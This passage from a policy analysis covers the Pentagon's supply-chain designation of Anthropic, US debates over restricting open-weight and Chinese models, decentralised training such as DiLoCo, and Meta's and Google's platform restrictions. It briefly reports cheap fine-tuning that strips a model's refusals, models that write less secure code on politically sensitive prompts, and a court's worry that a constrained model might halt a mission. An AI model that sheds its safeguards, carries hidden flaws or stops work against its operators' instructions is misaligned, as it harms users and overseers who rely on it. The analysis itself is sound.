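| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about sabotage by an adversary | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, the department excluded it for refusing a contract term |
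| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence very thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo, in which an official called Anthropic a "hostile party" and warned that it could disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government was also discussing how to work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company. She said the department was free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

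The appeals court voted 2–1 for the government. The majority read the 2018 law as covering a supplier that restricts its product openly and for good reasons, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no hidden switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and the military would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also raised the concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a mission to fail.

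The government had one incident to support this worry. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the official behind the memo said this made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

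Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the 2018 law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract. She also thought that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the ruling lets the government use a defence against foreign spying to coerce suppliers.

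The rulings on what counts as a supply chain risk can both stand, because the two laws define the term differently. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging the same officials' reasons for acting in the same week. Deference to the government explains part of the difference. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

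The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. By early October the military had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had to move Maven, its system for analysing intelligence, to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

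The full court had not ruled by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full courts rehear very few cases, though, so three examples don't show how likely a rehearing is here.

### A check on the state or a private veto

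A company refused to help with mass surveillance, and the government tried to cut it off from much of its business. People who worry mainly about governments see the dispute as the state overriding a check on its power. Stead and Hobbs list mass surveillance and targeted repression among the ways AI could disempower a majority.

People who worry mainly about firms object that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Most people might like the two limits Anthropic chose, but another company could use the same leverage to block aid to an ally or extract favours.

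Both interpretations depend on how easily the government can replace the supplier. If Claude had been the only adequate model, Anthropic's terms would have been close to a veto. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, and the military replaced Claude in about seven months. So Anthropic didn't have a veto, and its contract was only a weak check, because one supplier's limits don't protect people if a competitor will do the work without them.

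The government's response is more informative than Anthropic's refusal. One of the clearer signs of concentrating power in this dispute is the order that military suppliers stop using Claude even in unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounts. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order this. The order is much more probable if officials wanted to deter other companies from refusing than if they only wanted a different supplier. The government's other actions are weaker evidence. Any dissatisfied customer might cancel a contract, and removing Claude from military systems could reflect a sincere fear that it would fail, but neither motive explains the wider order.

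Congress could settle the question of surveillance itself by requiring agencies to get a warrant before they buy data that they would need a warrant to collect directly. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

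## Restrictions on open-weight AI models

Anthropic could try to limit how the US military used Claude because the military could get the model only on Anthropic's terms. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up that control, because people can keep and retrain the copies they have downloaded.

Open-weight models could spread power in two ways. Customers with a free alternative can bargain harder with the sellers of closed models, even if they never switch. Small companies can also build on models they could not have afforded to train. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives examples from a congressional investigation. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, including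 for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. It has not paid a Chinese developer for them.

Open weights can also strengthen governments. A police force could use an open model to analyse citizens' records, and no supplier could refuse to help. If the Department of War had relied on an open model, it would have had no contract limits to dispute with a supplier.

### Why security officials worry

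Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. According to the same investigation, it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Developers of open models also can't block an abusive user or fix a weakness for everyone at once, as developers of closed models can. They can only publish a better version and hope that people use it.

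Zhipu's model is the main example in the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) report on the investigation, published in November. An American AI developer had found that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and that its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company that made this comparison competes with Zhipu, so it had some reason to stress the danger. The US government's standards agency, NIST, separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

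The report also describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but it does not show that the attacker needed one.

Officials also worry about what a developer may have hidden in a model. A company that downloads a model's weights can tell little from them about how the model will behave in an unusual situation. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Other companies can unknowingly pass on such a flaw when they modify a model, rename it and sell it inside another product. Cursor's users learned that its model was built on a Chinese one only after an independent developer identified the base model.

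### From SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

Open-model developers fought California's SB 1047 partly because, as first drafted, it would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. The bill would also have made developers partly responsible for versions modified by others. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, argued that this would discourage open releases.

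Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model responsible for the result. But spending $4,400 to remove a model's safeguards falls far below that threshold, so the original developer would still have had to guard against their removal.

In July 2024, while California was debating the bill, the US commerce department advised the federal government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. Its report focused on marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to that already posed by closed models and other existing technology. Publication adds little danger if a criminal could get equally good help elsewhere. The department thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended collecting more.

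Attention moved to China after DeepSeek released an open-weight model in January 2025. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's model could count as importing it. Congress did not pass the bill.

Other lawmakers focused on government use. In April 2025 the House select committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. Two months later the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The bill would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China's Communist Party or other foreign adversaries unless they obtained special approval, MeriTalk reported. It would not affect a private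 company that used DeepSeek's model for its own business.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported open-weight models. It proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to compute and left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. The plan also argued that American open models could become global standards and that this would give the United States strategic influence. The House committee chairs later described a very similar Chinese aim as a threat.

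### The letters of summer 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. By then, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz.

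The letter presents open weights as a way to stop the gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands". It argues that they let start-ups and universities use advanced models cheaply and protect customers from depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can recall a published model. They reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure.

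None of the first 25 companies to sign the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three leading AI companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain the most from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

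This is weak evidence against the idea that the leading developers are jointly trying to suppress open models. Companies give up almost nothing by signing a letter, and both were being criticised for their absence. They can also keep their best models closed while defending other companies' right to publish.

Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do little for security, since the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Distillation means training one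 model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Masnick (2026) was unconvinced. The full title of his reply, which begins *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of just wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Chips and distillation do help Chinese developers compete, so Amodei's measures would probably weaken Anthropic's strongest open-weight rivals. However, the chip controls would also affect closed Chinese models, including any that a developer trained secretly for the army, so they fit Amodei's stated fear better than a ban on open weights would.

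The signatories and Amodei also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where a company can use the same model as its attackers to find and repair a flaw. Amodei's is biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own examples. That would support the conclusion of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, that rules should depend on a model's capabilities and risks, not on openness alone.

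On 28 July employees of the leading AI developers published a second letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories feared that AI systems might soon automate AI research while developers were under intense competitive pressure.

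The first letter favours wider access and the second a more controlled frontier, but a person could consistently support both. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the second letter does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI signed the first letter and endorsed the second. The letters conflict mainly over the most capable models, because an agreement to slow down would be difficult to enforce if anyone could download a frontier model and continue developing it.

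*Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that the letters together point to a two-tier arrangement in which customisable models spread throughout the economy while a few companies keep the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them. This arrangement, which neither letter proposes, could result from rules that allowed open models only below a fixed level of capability, particularly if the leading companies chose the level.

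### The House chairs' report

The chairs of the House homeland security committee and the select committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November 2026. They concluded that American companies were adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions. They also recommended barring them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

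They also want the United States to build an alternative. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a standard for recording where a model came from. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the chairs urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. These proposals suggest that the chairs don't want to suppress open AI in general.

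The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from the telecommunications company Huawei, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. But the food delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and one embedded in a larger system within six months. DoorDash has an interest in playing down the difficulty, and it signed the July letter. Even so, six months is much shorter than the years it took to remove the telecommunications equipment.

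The comparison with Huawei also fails because a Chinese company could stop selling Huawei parts, but it can't stop Airbnb from running a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. It could, however, withhold the next version. The chairs say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that needed the newest model would then have to switch suppliers or pay, while one that needed only a customer service assistant might not be affected.

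The ban is still only a recommendation, and both chairs belong to the party that lost control of Congress in November. But the idea has had support from both parties, so a new majority could revive it.

### Who gains from each restriction

The table shows who would gain from each of the main measures, whether a narrower rule could address the stated danger, and whether the measure also applies to American developers.

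| Measure | Likely winners | A narrower rule | American models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's original shutdown duty | Closed developers, who can switch their models off | Cover only copies the developer controls | Yes |
| Hawley's import ban | American developers, open and closed | Restrict Chinese models only in sensitive systems | No |
| House chairs' bar on sensitive uses | American suppliers to government and infrastructure | Test every model used for those purposes, whatever its origin | No |
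| Amodei's tests before release | Closed developers, if open models find the tests harder to pass | Test only for specified, severe dangers | Yes |

The House chairs' measure is already fairly narrow. It covers contract work, not everything a contractor does, and would leave Airbnb free to use Qwen for customer service. The order that military suppliers stop using Claude even in unrelated work went much further. Testing all models used in sensitive systems would be fairer to foreign developers, but it might miss a deliberately hidden flaw, which is a reasonable argument for considering where a model came from.

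A rule that restricts models by nationality could still reduce the use of open-weight models, because most of the best ones are Chinese. In the latest independent ranking that the chairs reviewed, the highest-placed American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A company that had to give up its Chinese model might therefore replace it with a closed American one. Harry Godfrey, who represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban on open models would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies (ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). If Congress barred Chinese models without funding open American replacements, the sellers of closed models would gain most.

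The administration has also considered requiring companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. This would discourage use without prohibiting it, and might help customers who care about security. But if the government's aim was to find vulnerable systems, companies could disclose the same information privately to a security agency. Public disclosure would do more to shift business to American developers.

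Amodei's tests are the hardest measure to judge, because a rule can set the same requirements for open and closed models and still exclude only open ones. Suppose two models could both help someone build a biological weapon. The closed developer could argue that it monitors users and blocks suspicious requests, while the open developer couldn't prevent someone from removing its safeguards. A regulator might approve the closed model and reject the open one for sincere safety reasons, and the closed developer would still benefit from losing an open competitor.

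The capability level at which such a rule applies therefore matters. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A rule that stopped only models with a demonstrated ability to cause mass casualties would not affect most open-weight models. If a regulator rejected open models for ordinary failings that it tolerated in closed ones, that would be a much stronger sign that it was protecting closed developers.

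Rules on distillation raise a similar problem. American agencies accuse six leading Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale, and the House chairs say the developers used fraudulent accounts. A law against fraud would address the use of such accounts, while a ban on distillation would also stop legitimate American start-ups from using the technique and would help the companies whose models others want to learn from. Both Amodei and the signatories of the July letter say they prefer targeted measures, but they may disagree about what those measures should restrict.

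*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the United States had not imposed a blanket ban by October 2026. The American measures so far look more like rivalry with China than a campaign against open AI, and that rivalry would probably exist whether or not power was concentrating in American firms. Rivalry with China would be a harder way to explain a rule that restricted all open models but not equally capable closed ones.

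### Capability, price and use

How far open-weight models can spread power depends partly on how capable they are. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April 2026, put Chinese frontier AI about seven months behind American AI. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at three to twelve months. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the report also found that Chinese systems cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones on some platforms. These estimates cover Chinese AI as a whole, but most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

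A seven-month lag matters little to a company that wants software to answer customers' questions, but it could matter a lot in a cyberattack. It could also matter a lot if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leaders might then make several years' worth of today's progress in that time. The lag also varies by capability. If the comparison between Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview is right, open models took only about five months to match a capability that its developer had considered too dangerous to release widely.

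Recent releases don't suggest that anyone has managed to suppress open models. In late October 2026, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much.

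If that cost comparison covers the whole test, Ergo cost about an eighth as much for each task it completed. That would be excellent value for a company with many routine tasks that it could easily check, but not for one that needed the remaining 20%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so Chinese developers were still ahead in at least some respects.

Measures of use are less reliable than the capability tests. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository of open models over about a year, according to the House chairs' report. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and use it millions of times, or download it repeatedly and never use it. In October 2026, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were also Chinese. OpenRouter measures use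 by the amount of text processed, which is better than counting downloads. But its customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most people do, and its figures exclude the business that OpenAI and Anthropic do directly with their own customers.

Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year from closed models alone, even though much cheaper alternatives are available. Many customers evidently still consider its models worth the price, and competition from open models hasn't stopped the company from growing very quickly.

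### The compute behind open models

In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that publishing weights does little by itself to disperse power. They accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and extend. But creating a competitive model requires data, skilled labour, software tools and compute, and a few companies control much of these. Those companies can then profit from work that others do with their open models, and may also appeal to openness to resist regulation.

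Even running a large open model requires a lot of hardware. If each of Large 4's trillion parameters takes one byte, the weights alone occupy 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights would take at least 13 chips. The weights are more than 200 times the size of Stable Diffusion, The Blaze's example of a small but useful model. Most companies that want to use the largest open models will have to rent computers.

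Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sell compute, which helps explain why they support open weights. Suppose a task needs $1 of compute and a closed developer charges $5 for it. With an open model, the customer might pay little more than $1. If the lower price led customers to run three times as many tasks, the companies selling compute would earn three times as much, while the closed developer would lose the business. Open weights would then weaken one group of powerful companies and strengthen another. A policy that replaced Chinese models with Ergo could have a similar result, since Amazon is already the largest cloud company.

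However, renting compute to run an open model leaves a customer less dependent on a single company than using a closed model does. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so the customer can switch providers without changing the model or losing its own modifications. Customers of a closed model have to accept whatever the developer decides. Nvidia has a stronger position than the cloud companies because most of them buy its chips.

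Widder and colleagues are more persuasive about who will make the next generation of models. The House chairs attribute much of China's progress to distillation of American models, state investment funds and subsidised compute. If they are right, even the most successful open developers have depended on large American laboratories and the Chinese government. If these developers stopped publishing, people could keep using the copies they had downloaded, but those copies would gradually fall behind closed models, and few users could afford to train a replacement.

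## Obstacles to decentralised training and to competing AI services

People who could not afford to train a large model alone might be able to train one together. In decentralised training, machines in many places or under many owners train one model over ordinary networks. So far, models trained this way are much smaller than frontier models. That could be because the method is technically hard, because it costs more, or because someone is obstructing these projects.

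An obstacle counts as resistance only if it is a deliberate attempt to exclude. A rough test is whether the obstacle would disappear if one company or government changed its mind. Google's ban on an app would meet this test because Google could lift it, whereas a slow internet connection would not. Costs are harder to classify. A small developer pays more per chip because it buys fewer of them, even if nobody is trying to exclude it, but a supplier can also set a price too high for any competitor to pay.

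### How DiLoCo works

Developers train a model in many small steps. In each step, every machine processes different data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The machines then combine their results before starting the next step. This works well inside a data centre, where the links between machines are extremely fast.

Decentralised training over the internet would be impractical if the machines had to exchange a full update after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the calculation for each step takes ten seconds, the machines spend 94% of their time waiting.

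Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way for sites to communicate much less often. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. With M sites, one round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
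3. The sites exchange their changes and average them: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θₘ − θ).
4. They update the shared model to θ + ηΔ, where η controls the size of the update, and begin again.

If one parameter starts at 2.0 and ends at 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 at four sites, the average change is 0.2. With η = 1, the next round starts from 2.2. The full method also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current round.

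With H = 500, the sites exchange data once every 500 steps, instead of at every step as in ordinary training. In the example above, 500 steps would take almost 24 hours with ordinary training and 86 minutes with DiLoCo.

The copies can drift apart between exchanges, making their average worse than any of them. Douillard and colleagues found that this didn't happen when eight groups of machines trained a model on a standard collection of web text. The model was as good as one trained in the ordinary way, with 500 times less communication. Training also worked well when machines dropped out or joined partway through. These were small models, but *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) extended the work to larger ones. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version in which sites keep training while their updates are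 in transit.

DiLoCo still requires each site to have enough memory for a whole copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores the latest changes and a record of earlier ones. A trillion-parameter model, the size of Mistral's Large 4, would need 16,000 gigabytes at every site, or at least 200 Nvidia H100 chips. A university might have that many, but a volunteer with a gaming computer doesn't. Developers can split a model between sites instead, but the sites then have to communicate much more.

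Google published DiLoCo for anybody to use, which is weak evidence against the idea that leading companies are suppressing decentralised training. Google also has its own reasons to want the method, since a company with data centres on several continents could use it to train one model across all of them. The training would then be spread over many sites, but one company would still own all the machines.

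### The gap with the frontier

Two of the best-known models trained by scattered participants are INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect released in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, from 2026. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training text).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Times smaller than 10²⁶ |
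|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 210 |

The last column uses the compute threshold in California's SB 53, which frontier developers have already exceeded. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs, but that their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

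That is probably too optimistic. Growing 20-fold is harder for a project that already uses thousands of chips than for one that starts with a few dozen, because somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a large company pays $2 an hour for each chip, while independent sites pay $3 and need 20% more computing to get the same result. The decentralised model then costs 1.8 times as much to train. Even if nobody opposes the project, its organisers have to cover the extra cost and check the updates that strangers send, since a malicious participant could corrupt the model.

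Decentralised projects can avoid much of the cost of training by improving an existing model. In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an open-weight model from Alibaba with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This method suits slow connections because sites can generate the attempts separately. But starting from existing models makes decentralised developers depend on large companies continuing to publish weights.

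### Compute thresholds and customer checks

Decentralised training runs are still too small to fall under the strictest AI safety laws. If they grew 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a year and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than two.

These laws impose duties on a developer or provider, but a network of strangers may have no obvious one. A regulator could treat whoever wrote the software and selected the data as the developer. If nobody was in charge, the network might be unable to comply, just as open-model developers could not have met SB 1047's original shutdown duty. Lawmakers could create this problem without having thought about decentralised training.

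Governments could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US commerce department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. SB 1047 would have required similar checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a model the bill covered.

The policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the safety case for such checks in 2023. A government can't easily see what someone plans to do with software, but frontier training needs a huge number of chips, which are physical and hard to hide. Checking only the largest customers could reveal a dangerous project early and leave nearly everyone else alone. It could also close a gap in export controls, since a company barred from buying advanced chips can sometimes rent them.

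Decentralised training weakens this argument because it can split a conspicuous project into parts that are hard to notice. If cloud companies had to check anyone who rents 1,000 chips, a project could rent 100 from each of 20 companies and use 2,000 without facing a check. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, had a similar gap. Its reporting rule for large computing clusters covered machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, so it did not cover a network spread across the internet.

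To close the gap, regulators would have to lower the limit and make cloud companies share records. Many universities and start-ups would then face checks too. A sincere regulator might consider that burden justified, so a rule that reaches small decentralised projects is only modest evidence of an attempt to protect incumbents.

The check's requirements are more informative. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent compute to AI developers and also compete with them. They learn little from confirming a customer's identity, but a description of the planned model and its release date could be commercially valuable. A government agency could collect those details itself. If a rule gave the details to the cloud companies, or let the companies turn away customers who had passed the check, it would look much more like a way to exclude competitors.

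### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has more than two billion users. Businesses can connect their software to it through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API, which AI companies used until late 2025 to offer their assistants. Users could message ChatGPT, for example, as they would any other contact.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the WhatsApp interface. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) explains that the ban applied only where AI was the main service on offer, so a travel agency could still answer its customers with a chatbot. The ban applied to new providers immediately, and existing ones had to leave by 15 January 2026, after which Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one on WhatsApp.

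This clearly meets the test for exclusion, because the competitors' software already worked on WhatsApp, access cost them nothing, and a single company, Meta, ended that access. Whether Meta had a good reason is still disputed.

A Meta spokesperson said chatbots had strained systems not designed to support them, according to GDN Online. That could well be true, because people exchange far more messages with an assistant than with an airline. But Meta could have dealt with the strain without removing every competitor, by limiting the number of messages or charging enough to cover the cost of carrying them.

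In March 2026, after the European Commission objected to Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp, Meta moved to charging them a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee too high for competitors to sustain. Her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) give no figure, but a fee could work as a ban. For example, if Meta charged five cents per reply, a person who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's developer $30 a month, which a free service could hardly recover. Whether a fee is exclusionary depends on how it compares with Meta's own costs and with what other businesses pay. Meta offered a month of free access in May, as Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

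Competition authorities in several places have acted:

| Authority | Action | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Ordered Meta to suspend the ban, December 2025 | Investigation due to end by 31 December 2026 |
| Brazil | Suspended the ban, with daily fines of R$250,000, January 2026 | Temporary order |
| European Union | Ordered Meta to restore free access, June 2026 | Temporary order; Meta has appealed |
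| United Kingdom | Opened an investigation, December 2026 | Considering a temporary order |

Italy's case began in July 2025 with a different complaint, that Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp and displayed it more prominently than competing services. The Italian Competition Authority added Meta's ban to the case that November and ordered Meta to suspend it on 24 December (*A576*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority opened investigation into Meta for alleged abuse of dominant position* gives the date by which the authority expects to finish.

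On 9 June 2026, the EU ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission can fine a company that disobeys such an order up to 10% of its annual turnover. It found that Meta had "at first sight" abused a dominant position, but this judgement is provisional.

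The Commission had used this power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It acted before finishing its investigation because European competition cases are slow, and a small AI company could close long before one ends. Cases take almost four years on average, according to a study cited in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*, and the case over Google's shopping service ran from 2010 to 2024. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest.

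Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach", as Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. This is a fair point about OpenAI, which needs little help finding users, but it is less persuasive about smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera also named. Meta has also argued that assistants don't need WhatsApp because people can find them in app stores and on websites, but this is truer of ChatGPT than of a little-known newcomer.

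The Commission rejected both this argument and the claim of technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the full decision published in October. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, says Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by mid-July, and people in the European Economic Area could use it free of charge, as Hasırcıoğlu (2026) reported in *ChatGPT WhatsApp'a Geri Döndü*.

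Meta then did something similar in Britain, where the EU's order doesn't apply. In November 2026 it launched an AI agent called Muse there and withdrew WhatsApp access from some competing agents, according to the British regulator. AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026) reports that the regulator opened its investigation on 9 December. Meta said there was "no reason" for the regulator to intervene.

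The British episode makes technical strain a less likely explanation for the original ban. By then, Meta's systems had been carrying competitors' assistants in Europe for months, and Meta introduced the new restrictions at the same time as its own product. Strain remains possible, since agents may put more load on the system than chatbots do, but the timing is much more likely if Meta wanted to protect Muse.

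The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that a company with power in one market tried to extend it to AI, but much weaker evidence that the attempt is succeeding, since the EU reversed the ban within five months of it taking full effect. The order only restores access, but Meta AI is still built into the app, and many people will probably use whichever assistant they see first.

### Google's registration rule for Android developers

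Android, Google's phone operating system, has always let people install apps from outside Google's store, a practice known as sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register with it even if they distributed their apps elsewhere. According to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026), the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google plans to extend them worldwide in 2027.

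The rules apply to all apps, not AI apps in particular. They matter here because Google makes both Android and the Gemini assistant, and a small developer may want to offer an AI app without Google's approval.

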